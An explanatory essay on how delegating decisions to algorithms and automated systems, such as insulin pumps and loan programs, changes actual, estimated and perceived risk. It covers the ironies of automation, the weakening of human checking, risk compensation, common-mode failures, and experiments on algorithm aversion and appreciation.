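# Delegating decisions to algorithms and automated systems: what happens to actual and perceived risk

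## Actual risk, estimated risk and perceived risk

Delegating a decision to an algorithm or an automated system means letting a machine make or carry out a decision that a person used to make. Banks delegate the approval of small loans, for example, and warehouses delegate the reordering of stock. "Risk" has several meanings, and delegation can lower risk in one sense while raising it in another. However, those who introduce such systems often assume that the machine replaces the person and nothing else changes (the substitution assumption), and therefore that fewer errors mean less risk.

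People with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin, have to decide several times a day how much to inject. Too little can cause acids to build up to dangerous levels in the blood over hours or days, and too much can push blood sugar so low that the person loses consciousness. An automated insulin delivery system takes over much of this decision. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a program calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. Whether the patient is now safer is a question with three answers, one each for actual, estimated and perceived risk.

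The actual risk of an automated insulin pump is what can go wrong and how likely it is, whatever anyone believes about it. The sensor may read too high, so that the pump gives too much insulin, or the tube may block during the night. But a tired patient can no longer miscount a dose that the program sets. The estimated risk is the figure that analysts derive from trials, fault reports and a model. The perceived risk is the patient's view of how likely and how bad the harm is. Actual risk is also called ontological risk, after the branch of philosophy that deals with what exists. Estimated and perceived risk together make up epistemological risk, meaning risk as people know it or believe it to be.

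Actual, estimated and perceived risk can change independently. A faulty software update to a medical device raises the actual risk immediately, but the estimated risk doesn't change because it comes from last year's trial. The patient may feel safer than ever after months of undisturbed sleep.

### The risk formula and what it leaves out

Analysts most often calculate risk as possible harms weighted by their probabilities:

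R = Σ pᵢhᵢ

Here hᵢ is the size of the i-th possible harm, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over all the harms on the analyst's list. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk and Uncertainty* (Gottschalk-Mazouz, 2019) calls the single-harm version by its common nickname, the "insurance formula". The European Union's AI Act uses the same two quantities, defining risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

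Expected loss leaves out the spread of possible losses. Suppose that clerks decide 10,000 applications a month, and that each decision has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of an error costing €100. The expected loss is 10,000 × 0.001 × €100 = €1,000 a month. Suppose a program then replaces the clerks. It makes no isolated errors, but each month there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that makes all 10,000 decisions wrong, at a cost of €1 million. The expected loss is again €1,000, but the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, rises from about €316 a month to about €31,600. Aven (2010), a Norwegian specialist in risk analysis, criticises expected values for the same reason. He gives the example of nuclear accidents and terrorism, where an expected toll of 0.01 deaths is compatible with an event that kills millions.

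The clerks make a few errors practically every month, so their manager knows roughly how often errors happen. The program runs without any in 999 months out of 1,000. An error-free record is reassuring but gives the manager little information about how likely a fault is. After two years without one, the usual 95 per cent upper confidence limit for the monthly probability of a fault is still about 12 per cent, more than a hundred times the true figure in the example.

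The sum also leaves out who bears the harm. Merkelsen (2011), in *The Expert-lay Controversy in Risk Research and Management*, notes that an unequal distribution changes the question from how safe is safe enough to how fair the distribution is. Gottschalk-Mazouz explains that a utilitarian considers the total, while a theory of individual rights requires those who benefit from a gamble to compensate those whom it makes worse off.

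Even the total depends on the unit of counting. In Gottschalk-Mazouz's example, flying may be riskier than driving per hour but less risky per kilometre. The unit matters a good deal for delegation because machines are cheap to run and tend to make more decisions than people did. If a program halves the error rate per decision but makes four times as many decisions a year, it produces twice as many errors.

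An estimate of risk also depends on the quality of the knowledge behind its probabilities. Aven imagines an analyst in the 1970s who has to state the probability that a diver working for the offshore oil industry will develop health problems from diving within thirty years. Nothing known at the time gives strong grounds for alarm, and the analyst writes down 1 per cent. Many of the divers went on to suffer severe health problems. The 1 per cent may have been a fair reading of the evidence, but nobody could tell from the number alone how little was understood about what diving does to the body over decades. Aven therefore wants every statement of risk to include the background knowledge behind the probabilities and the uncertainties that they do not capture. A confidence interval is not enough, because it reflects the variation in the data and not whether the data are relevant to the case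 at hand.

Newly delegated decisions often resemble the divers' case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk contrasts the failure rate of a component that has a long, well-documented record of use with experts' estimates for a new type of component. A person who has made a decision for years has a long record like the first component's, but there are usually only estimates for the machine that takes over, so the same figure for R can rest on much less knowledge for the machine than for the person.

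*AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) argues that the AI Act's definition of risk is not detailed enough for assessing or reducing the risks of AI. The paper keeps probability and severity but borrows a finer breakdown from research on natural disasters. The hazard is the source of harm, such as a volcanic eruption. Exposure is the people and things the eruption would reach, and vulnerability is how badly it would harm them, given their shelters and evacuation plans. The breakdown is useful for delegated decisions because delegating can lower one component while raising another. A dosing program may make fewer mistakes than the average patient, which lowers the hazard. But if a million patients use the same program, a single mistake in it reaches all of them, so exposure is higher. Patients who have not worked out a dose in years are also more vulnerable if the pump fails.

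### Whether actual risk exists apart from anyone's knowledge

Calling a risk "actual" implies that analysts and users can be right or wrong about it. Researchers have disagreed for decades over whether they can. In *Metatheoretical foundations for post-normal risk*, the sociologist Rosa (1998) took a realist view, in which risks exist whether or not anyone notices them, but evidence supports some claims about them better than others. A realist therefore need not accept every official figure as true. Rosa defined a risk as a situation or event in which something people value is at stake and the outcome is uncertain.

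Aven and Renn (2009), in *On risk defined as an event where the outcome is uncertain*, accepted that this was a sound basis for research but found it awkward to use. If a risk is an event or a state of the world, nobody can call it high or low, or compare two options by their risk. An accidental overdose is a risk with every insulin pump, so under Rosa's definition it makes no sense to say that one pump carries more of that risk than another. Aven and Renn proposed defining risk as uncertainty about the consequences of an activity, together with the severity of those consequences. Rosa (2010), in *The logical status of risk*, replied that a definition that combines what exists with what people know about it contradicts itself. Aven and Renn (2010), in *Response to Professor Eugene Rosa's viewpoint to our paper*, conceded that keeping the two apart is attractive but maintained that the practical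 difficulties remain.

Aven also argues that uncertainty is itself objective, at least in the sense that everyone would agree on it. No one disputes that a fire can break out whatever anybody thinks, or that the future is unknown. Probabilities that express an analyst's degree of belief are not objective in this sense, because they vary with the analyst. The argument is weaker than it seems, because people can agree that something is unknown and still differ in how uncertain they are about it. An engineer who has read the pump's code, for example, is less uncertain about tomorrow's glucose readings than the patient who wears the pump. Rosa's complaint about mixing the world with knowledge of the world therefore has some merit here.

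The psychologist Paul Slovic goes further and rejects objective risk altogether. Slovic (1999) writes in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that danger is real but risk is socially constructed, and that assessing risk always blends science with judgment. In *The Psychology of risk*, he argues that this applies to experts too, so a nuclear engineer's estimate of the chance of an accident and a toxicologist's estimate of the chance of cancer are no more "real risk" than a layperson's impression. Science News' *Risky Business* reports that he illustrated this view in his classes with a baseball umpire who says pitches are nothing until he calls them.

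Slovic's view draws on surveys that he and his colleagues ran from the 1970s on, in which people rated dozens of activities and technologies for riskiness and other qualities. Laypeople rated a hazard as riskier when they dreaded it, found it unfamiliar or felt they had no control over it, while experts' ratings followed expected deaths more closely. Critics have since questioned the surveys' method. Merkelsen also cites research in which experts who judged hazards outside their own narrow field reacted much as laypeople do. Managers who buy decision systems are usually judging hazards outside their field too.

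Delegation affects actual, estimated and perceived risk. Because it gives control to an unfamiliar device, perceived risk may rise at first even where actual risk falls, then decline as people get used to the device, even though the device has not changed. Experiments are needed to find out how much people will give up to keep control. The initial fear may still be reasonable. Aven, in *An uncertainty‐based risk perspective on risk perception and communication*, observes that research on risk perception has mostly judged people against probabilities and expected values. If uncertainty is a main component of risk, someone who is wary of a machine with a short record may be responding to a lack of knowledge that is not visible in the probability figure.

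The positions lead to different ways of judging the insulin system. A realist like Rosa would hold that the patient, the manufacturer and the regulator can all be wrong at once, and that it makes sense to keep looking for unlisted failures even when every estimate is good. Aven and Renn would compare life with the device and life without it, and would count limited knowledge against the device even if its estimated failure rate equalled the patient's own. Slovic's approach is to ask which harms the people who produced the estimate counted, over what period, and on whose judgment. If patients dread an overdose during sleep far more than the statistics seem to warrant, the statistics may leave out something that matters to them.

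*A framework for understanding and dealing with tensions in risk science* (Ylönen and Aven, 2025) still describes a field with opposing schools. Much of their disagreement need not be resolved to compare delegated decisions. Slovic grants that the dangers are real, which is enough to say that a system harmed more people than its owners expected. Calling an actual risk high or low also requires a likelihood that does not depend on belief. Such a likelihood has its clearest meaning where there are many similar cases. Aven allows talk of "chances" only where one can construct a population of similar units, and declines to define a chance for a terrorist attack. Thousands of patients with the same pump come close to such a population. An agency that introduces a one-off program has no such population, and its first good or bad year is weak evidence about the actual risk.

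### Risk for those who decide, danger for those affected

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished risk from danger, a distinction that the formula cannot express. A possible harm is a risk for the person whose decision may bring it about, and a danger for those who are merely exposed to it. Gottschalk-Mazouz retells Luhmann's example of the umbrella. Before umbrellas existed, anyone who had to go out was in danger of getting wet. Once people own umbrellas, getting wet is a risk, because they can choose to carry one. Carrying it also creates the risk of losing it. A technical device can thus turn a danger into a risk and create new risks.

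Gottschalk-Mazouz doubts that ordinary language supports these labels. People speak of the risk of a meteor strike, which nobody decides on, and no one says that a danger is "0.01 per year". The objection to the wording is fair, but there is still a difference between choosing a gamble and being exposed to one that someone else chose.

Delegation often widens that difference. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar et al., 2025) describes a health insurer that uses a program to score applicants' future risk of illness and raises premiums or refuses cover based on the scores. It argues that applicants have good reason to distrust the program even if independent agencies have certified it, because the insurer gains when the scores are too high and applicants cannot see how they are calculated. In Luhmann's terms, the insurer takes a risk of loss from a wrong score, while the applicant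 faces a danger. A low error rate does not settle their disagreement, because the insurer is worried about wrong scores and the applicant is worried about losing cover, which can happen even with a perfectly accurate score.

A patient who chooses to wear the insulin pump takes a risk, but also faces a danger, because the individual doses follow a rule that engineers wrote and that rule may be flawed. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, give a reason why both apply to the same person. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they stress that it is always relative to who has it and at what level. A patient can lose control over single doses and gain control over their blood sugar, which is the goal they care about.

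### Advice, supervised action and direct control

How far the person who decides can still influence the outcome depends on how much of the work the machine does. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop with three functions: sensing the surroundings, deciding what to do next, and intervening. A machine that gives advice, such as an insulin calculator that displays a dose, senses and recommends an action, which a person carries out or declines to. Under direct control, the machine's output takes effect without a person having to act on it, as when an insulin pump delivers the dose itself. Supervised action is direct control in which a person watches the machine and can correct or stop it.

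The practical difference is that a patient who ignores the calculator gets no insulin, while the pump keeps running if the patient ignores it. The degree of delegation can also change without anyone altering a setting. During the day the patient can look at the readings and suspend the pump, but at night it runs unsupervised unless an alarm wakes the patient.

Two habits make people less likely to catch a machine's errors. Automation complacency is checking a machine less closely because it is usually right, as when a patient stops comparing a glucose sensor with a finger-prick test. Automation bias is trusting a machine's output, or the lack of an alarm, over other available evidence. For example, a patient who feels shaky and sweaty may do nothing because the display shows a normal value. Either habit can make the estimated risk too low, even if the machine itself has not changed. If analysts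 assumed that users would catch nine faults in ten, but users catch only five, then five times as many faults get through as estimated.

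## Why handing over a decision changes the risk

A planner who installs a better machine and expects users to check it as carefully as the old one is relying on the substitution assumption. The idea has a long history in engineering. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts proposed comparing people and machines function by function and giving each function to whichever performs it better. For example, if a machine calculates better and a person copes better with surprises, the machine should calculate and the person should wait for surprises. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) traces engineers' "MABA-MABA" lists ("men are better at, machines are better at") back to Fitts.

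Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject this method because automation changes the work around it qualitatively. People adapt their skills and routines to the machine, so the engineers end up with different functions from the ones they compared. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, give the example of a household robot whose owner no longer does the chore but needs different skills to set the robot's goals, watch its progress and step in when it goes wrong. Similarly, a patient with an insulin pump no longer calculates doses but has to change sensors, respond to alarms and judge whether a strange reading comes from the body or the device.

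The assumption is close enough to true for some devices, such as a home thermostat, which does a small, self-contained job and rarely needs supervision. It causes problems when a person still has to notice the machine's failures or take over from it.

### What remains for the person to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the job that automation leaves to people. It mainly covers operators in process industries such as chemical manufacturing. Bainbridge argues that a designer who considers operators unreliable will automate as much as possible. But the designer also makes mistakes, and leaves operators the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

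Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without practice, so an expert who has only monitored the system for years may perform like a beginner. Such an operator also can't easily tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction. In *Automation Myth Busting Series*, Dror and Yeo (2021) give the everyday example of drivers who rely on automatic parking and find parallel parking hard again. Researchers have since looked for the same loss of skill in doctors who use AI during colonoscopies.

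Taking over also requires knowledge. People retrieve knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and Bainbridge argues that operators develop working knowledge of a plant only by applying what they know and seeing the results. She feared that the automated plants of her day depended on skills their operators had learned under manual control, and that later generations would never acquire those skills. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process. In manually controlled plants, some came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to respond to a sudden failure doesn't have that time. Operators also tend to take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than average even though they have had less practice.

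Watching the machine is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The machine may also mask a fault by compensating for it. For example, a controller may keep opening a valve wider to make up for a leak until it can compensate no further, and the operator then faces a large problem without warning.

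If a company installs a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and do so faster, then checking its decisions as it makes them is what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and it is unclear why human judgment should be good enough to approve a decision if it wasn't good enough to make it.

*Ironies of Automation* suggests some remedies. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or practise on a simulator, and a plant that is cheap to stop could shut itself down. However, no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, and the most reliable systems may need the most training because their operators get the least practice. The paper is a short argument based on studies of plant control and attention, and it doesn't estimate how large the effects are. *Ironies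 of Generative AI* (2024) applies the same reasoning to programs that write text or code, whose users go from producing work to evaluating it. It cites studies in which users missed errors or had to spend time finding them later.

### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose a machine is wrong in a share p of cases, and the person checking it catches a share q of those errors. A wrong result gets through if the machine makes an error and the person misses it, so the share of wrong results is

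R = p(1 − q)

If a machine is wrong in 1 per cent of cases and its users catch half of its errors, 0.5 per cent of the final results are wrong. Suppose an upgrade lowers the machine's error rate to 0.8 per cent, but its users relax and catch only a tenth of the errors. Now 0.72 per cent of the final results are wrong. Uncaught errors have risen by 44 per cent even though the machine makes a fifth fewer errors.

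| Machine's error rate | Share of errors that people catch | Wrong results per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 50 |
| 0.8% | 50% | 40 |
| 0.8% | 10% | 72 |
| 0.4% | 10% | 36 |
| 0.4% | 0% | 40 |

Under the substitution assumption, a planner would have expected the upgrade to leave 40 wrong results per 10,000 instead of 72. With subscripts 1 and 2 for before and after, an upgrade lowers the risk only if p₂(1 − q₂) < p₁(1 − q₁), or

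p₂/p₁ < (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₂)

In the example the right-hand side is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, so the new machine has to be wrong in less than about 0.56 per cent of cases to lower the risk. If its error rate is below 0.5 per cent, the share of wrong results that used to get through, the upgrade lowers the risk even if people stop checking completely. A small upgrade is more dangerous, especially where people used to check well. If they caught 90 per cent of errors and now catch 80 per cent, they miss twice the share they used to, and the machine has to halve its error rate to keep the risk the same.

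The closest evidence on how much checking weakens as errors become rarer comes from research on visual search, where people tend to miss rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of trials with a target fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, and attempts to reduce it have mostly had little success. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attributed most of the misses in their experiment with 60 people to drifting attention.

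But while the miss rate rose fourfold, targets became fifty times rarer, so the screeners missed about a twelfth as many targets per thousand trials as before. If people responded to rare machine errors in the same way, a much better machine would still be much safer. The comparison is imperfect, since the screeners searched for the targets themselves and no machine had already given them an answer. Still, it suggests that an upgrade backfires only if errors become rarer and people also relax more than the machine's improvement justifies.

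Checking an AI's work less as it improves can be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks an AI's drafts and wants to minimise total time, including the time someone else later spends on errors that got through. Finding an error takes five minutes of checking on average and repairing it takes ten, but an error that gets through takes 600 minutes to deal with later. If a draft still contains an error, each minute of checking has about a one in five chance of finding it, which saves 590 minutes. Another minute is therefore worthwhile while the probability that an error remains is above 5/590, or about 0.85 per cent. The worker stops at that point whether the AI makes errors in 10 per cent of drafts or in 2 per cent. A better AI therefore saves time but doesn't reduce the errors that get through until its own error rate falls below 0.85 per cent, when the worker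 stops checking altogether.

Delegation goes wrong when the worker misjudges the AI's reliability. In Lijo's model, a worker who believes that a fairly unreliable AI makes a tenth of the errors it really makes saves about 12 minutes per task but lets through ten times as many errors, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A worker who underestimates the AI by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. A more capable AI always improves joint performance if people judge it correctly, but if they overestimate it, greater capability makes joint performance worse over some range.

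Lijo also tested the model, but on an AI reviewer rather than on people. When told that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The model predicts that checking changes gradually, but the reviewer switched between checking nearly everything and nearly nothing.

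Employers can try to pay people to stay alert, but this gets more expensive as the machine improves. Suppose a check takes effort that the worker values at €1 and catches half of the errors, and the employer pays a bonus for each correct result. If the machine is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, checking raises the worker's chance of a bonus by only half a percentage point, so the bonus must be at least €200 to make checking worthwhile. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, it must be at least €2,000. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that the necessary pay grows without limit as the machine's errors become rarer, under any formula that bases pay only on accuracy. According to Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational manager may therefore prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

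Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and rewarding workers who find them. The incentive then depends on how many errors the employer plants, not on how many the machine makes. This is promising where the employer controls the machine's output, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case. Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it.

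### Risk compensation

Weaker checking is one way in which a safety improvement can change behaviour. The theory of risk compensation covers the general case, in which people take less care because they feel better protected. Let s be the safety of the device and b how riskily people behave. The total effect of a small improvement on the risk R is

dR/ds = ∂R/∂s + (∂R/∂b)(db/ds)

The first term is the direct effect of the improvement if behaviour stays the same, and it is negative because risk falls. The second term is the change in behaviour multiplied by the effect of that behaviour on risk, and it is positive if people become less careful. The substitution assumption leaves out the second term. In the checking example, the better machine lowers the share of wrong results by 0.1 percentage points if users keep catching half of its errors. Weaker checking then raises that share by 0.32 points,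 more than three times the direct reduction.

The theory became well known through research on road safety. The economist Sam Peltzman (1975), in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, examined American rules that required safety devices in cars. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without the devices. Peltzman concluded that offsetting behaviour had cancelled nearly all of this gain. Some of his data suggested that deaths had fallen among people in cars but risen among pedestrians. The psychologist Gerald Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, went further, arguing that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches it, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. If he is right, a safety device has no lasting effect on accident rates unless people also come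 to want less risk.

The main objection is that people usually offset only part of a safety gain by taking more risks. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003) found that seat belt use reduced deaths in the United States, with no significant sign that it made drivers more careless. Anti-lock brakes are a harder test of the objection because drivers can feel them working. A full offset is also doubtful as a general rule, because people can only respond to improvements they notice, and even then they have other reasons to be careful, such as fines, habit and concern for their passengers.

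People adjust their behaviour to the risk they perceive, but a device's direct effect depends on what it actually does. If they don't know about an improvement, they behave as before and get its full benefit. An advertised improvement that doesn't work may make them careless while providing no direct benefit. Someone who judges an improvement correctly shouldn't end up worse off, since they could also carry on as before. If they drive faster instead, they presumably value the time saved more than the added risk. Delegation is therefore most likely to make things worse overall when people overestimate the machine or when someone else bears the added risk, as pedestrians did in Peltzman's account.

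Organisations compensate too. Bradshaw and colleagues cite the "law of stretched systems", which says that people use every improvement to work faster or take on more, until the system is at its limit again. A hospital that buys a program to help its radiologists might give each of them more scans to read. Each radiologist would then have less time to check the program, even if they trusted it no more than before.

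### When one fault spoils many decisions

The program that replaced the clerks in the earlier example made common-mode errors, in which one fault makes many decisions wrong at the same time. Its expected loss equalled the clerks', but even a machine that does better than people on average can carry a risk of total failure. Suppose that people decide 10,000 cases a month, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of error. They make about 200 errors a month, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14, so the total is almost always between 160 and 240. The machine that replaces them makes no isolated errors but has a 1 per cent chance each month of a fault that spoils all 10,000 decisions. It makes 100 errors a month on average, half as many as the people, but with a standard deviation of about 995.

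Over ten years the people make about 24,000 errors. The machine has a 30 per cent chance of making none in that time. It makes fewer than the people unless the fault occurs three or more times, and the chance of that is about 12 per cent. If every error does the same harm, the machine is clearly the better choice.

The harm per error often isn't constant. Suppose the office can correct up to 500 errors a month before they do any harm. The people almost never make more than that, so their errors do almost no harm. When the machine fails, 9,500 errors remain uncorrected, an average of 95 a month over the long run. The machine therefore causes nearly all of the damage, even though it makes half as many errors as the people.

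People and machines do not always differ this sharply. Clerks who learned from the same faulty manual make the same mistakes, and even a slight correlation matters over many decisions. A correlation of 0.01 between any two decisions raises the standard deviation of the people's errors from 14 to about 141. A machine's total failure may also be easier to notice than scattered human mistakes. If someone stops the machine after 1,000 wrong decisions, its average falls from 100 errors a month to 10. How soon someone stops it depends largely on whether the wrong decisions look wrong. Staff would notice within hours if a program rejected every applicant, but a program that slightly underestimates everyone's income could run for years.

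Even a large number of correct decisions is weak evidence against such a fault. In Lijo's example, 352 error-free drafts are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that an AI is wrong in less than 0.85 per cent of drafts, but only if the drafts are independent. If a fault spoils either all of a month's decisions or none, 352 correct decisions from one month count as a single observation.

The same problem can arise across organisations. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) discuss "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. This can leave society worse off even if the algorithm is more accurate than each decision-maker alone. Suppose five banks each wrongly reject 10 per cent of good applicants, independently of one another. Only 1 good applicant in 100,000 is rejected by all five. If all the banks adopt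 a program that wrongly rejects 5 per cent, each bank halves its errors, but 1 good applicant in 20 is rejected by all five. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno do not consider this uniformity inevitable, since it depends on how many providers there are and how much their systems differ. Different algorithms can also fail together without sharing a fault if they react to one another, as trading programs do.

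### One gamble or a hundred thousand

Delegation also changes who chooses the risk. A driver who swerves to avoid a pedestrian decides for one car, while the company that programs self-driving cars decides in advance for every car that ends up in that situation. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Thoma uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of whom such a machine should act for. It could be the user, or the designers and regulators who control many machines at once. She argues that the answer affects how much risk the machine should take.

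In one of Thoma's cases, a rescue centre can send its only team to either of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. A risk-neutral decision-maker compares only the averages and chooses the second accident, where the team saves 1.5 people on average. Thoma thinks that many human coordinators would choose the first, and that this risk-averse choice would be neither irrational nor immoral. Most of them would face such a decision at most once in their career.

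The safe option looks unreasonably cautious to a designer when a program will make the choice a hundred times. Always choosing the first accident, the safe option, saves 100 people, while always choosing the second saves 150 on average, with a less than 0.5 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100.

In Thoma's second case, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. Staying in lane carries a 0.3 per cent chance of killing that person, while changing lanes carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Many drivers might stay in lane to rule out killing two people. But over 100,000 such situations, staying in lane kills about 300 people. Changing lanes kills about 200, with about a 0.7 per cent chance of killing more than 250. A user and a designer can therefore agree on every probability and the value of every life and still have reason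 to program the car differently.

Both solutions have drawbacks. If the machines follow their users' caution, more people will almost certainly die overall. If they follow the designer's reasoning, companies or governments take over choices that individuals used to make, and some machines will act in ways that their owners find reckless. Thoma thinks this also makes it hard to share responsibility. It seems unfair to blame users for a choice that makes sense only across thousands of cases, or to blame designers for the extra deaths caused by respecting users' caution.

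The people at risk may side with the designer. Suppose there are four people the team might save, one at the first accident and three at the second, and none of them knows in advance where they will be. Each has a 25 per cent chance of survival if the team always goes to the first accident and a 37.5 per cent chance if it always goes to the second. The case for the user's caution is stronger when people knowingly accept a risk to themselves, as when a patient would rather live with slightly high blood sugar than risk an overdose at night.

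The designer's argument also depends on the gambles being independent, which Thoma states as an assumption. A common-mode error would make them dependent. If all hundred rescues at the second accident succeed or fail together because they rely on the same flawed forecast, the choice is between saving 100 people for certain and a 50 per cent chance of saving 300. This is the single coordinator's gamble, a hundred times larger. A designer who controls many machines has good reason to be risk-neutral about their separate errors, but that reasoning does not extend to a fault they all share.

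### The comparison with unaided people

Many of these arguments compare a machine with a better-supervised version of itself, but the practical alternative is often a person working alone. If people are wrong in 2 per cent of cases and a machine leaves 0.72 per cent of results wrong, rejecting the machine because its results are checked carelessly means accepting almost three times as many errors, even if that carelessness has made it worse than its predecessor. Unaided people also get tired, lose concentration and forget what they rarely use, so the weaknesses that Bainbridge describes are no reason to prefer unaided people in general. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, who worry about delegation, accept that the question is "relative to what baseline" it helps or harms, and for whom.

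People with an automated aid may do worse than people without one if the aid is right less than about 70 to 75 per cent of the time, according to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand, so people watching a poor machine can be less attentive than people working without one.

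A fair test has to follow work done with and without the tool through to the final result. Lijo proposes recording how much time a tool saves and how many more errors get through than in unaided work. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it is worth using only if an error takes less than 18/0.03 = 600 minutes to deal with. The number of additional errors can be negative if the tool catches mistakes that people would have made.

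The unaided person in such a test usually still has full skills, but someone who has delegated for years may not. Suppose people used to be wrong in 2 per cent of cases, but are now wrong in 5 per cent of the cases they take over from the machine, which are 1 in every 100. If they and the machine together get 0.5 per cent of the other cases wrong, the overall error rate is about 0.55 per cent, almost three-quarters lower than before. But the machine may fail mainly in emergencies, where an error does much more harm. If an error in the cases people take over does a hundred times as much harm as one in the rest, and people used to get only 2 per cent of those cases wrong too, the expected harm is about 38 per cent higher than before delegation.

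## Experiments on how people behave when a machine decides

Whether delegation makes a decision safer depends partly on whether people use the machine, how closely they check it and what they tell it to do. In experiments, researchers can isolate this behaviour by changing one feature of the machine while keeping the task the same.

### Aversion to algorithms and appreciation of them

People often reject an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if their own mistakes are larger. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this reaction in *Algorithm Aversion* and demonstrated it in five studies. In one study, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They read eight facts about each of several real former students, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how the student had ranked among classmates. A statistical model made forecasts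 from the same facts. In a practice round, some participants saw how accurate the model was, some saw how accurate they were themselves, some saw both, and some skipped the round. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. The bonus was $1 for each of ten forecasts that came within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

The model's forecasts were off by 22 percentiles on average and the participants' by 27, so participants would have earned $1.78 by using the model and $1.38 by using their own forecasts. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it do better than they did. They rated their confidence in it at about 2.5 on a five-point scale, while the others rated theirs at about 3.1. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower their confidence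 in themselves. The pattern also appeared among 1,036 people online who ranked American states by number of airline passengers, although their errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. Someone who placed every student in the middle of the class would be wrong by about 25 percentiles on average. The model did only slightly better than this rule, and the participants did worse. Participants who saw the model miss by 22 percentiles correctly learned that the task was hard, but they were wrong to lose confidence in the model and not in themselves.

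Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

W = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

W measures how far a person moves from their first guess toward the advice, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it completely. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. All received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the true weight. Some read that it came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. W averaged 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the other people. At these averages, someone whose first guess was 143 pounds would move to 152 pounds on the algorithm's advice and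 to 149 on other people's.

Participants also gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to human advice when they predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how much one stranger would like another on a date (0.38 against 0.26). When Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the dating result, the researchers on average expected people to prefer human advice.

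The two sets of results are compatible because the participants faced different choices. Those who followed the algorithm's advice had never seen it make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that in the aversion studies, too, people who had seen neither forecaster perform chose the algorithm more often than not. Most people also trust their own judgment too much, and move only about a third of the way towards anyone's advice. This bias doesn't affect a choice between an algorithm and another adviser, but it does affect a choice between an algorithm and one's own estimate, and Logg and colleagues found that the preference for the algorithm weakened in that case. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

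An organisation that delegates a decision should expect more resistance from the people who used to make it than from customers choosing between two services. Giving the former decision-makers some influence may help. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing small changes may be worthwhile even if they make the forecasts a little worse, because otherwise nobody may use the algorithm.

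### What people will give up to keep control

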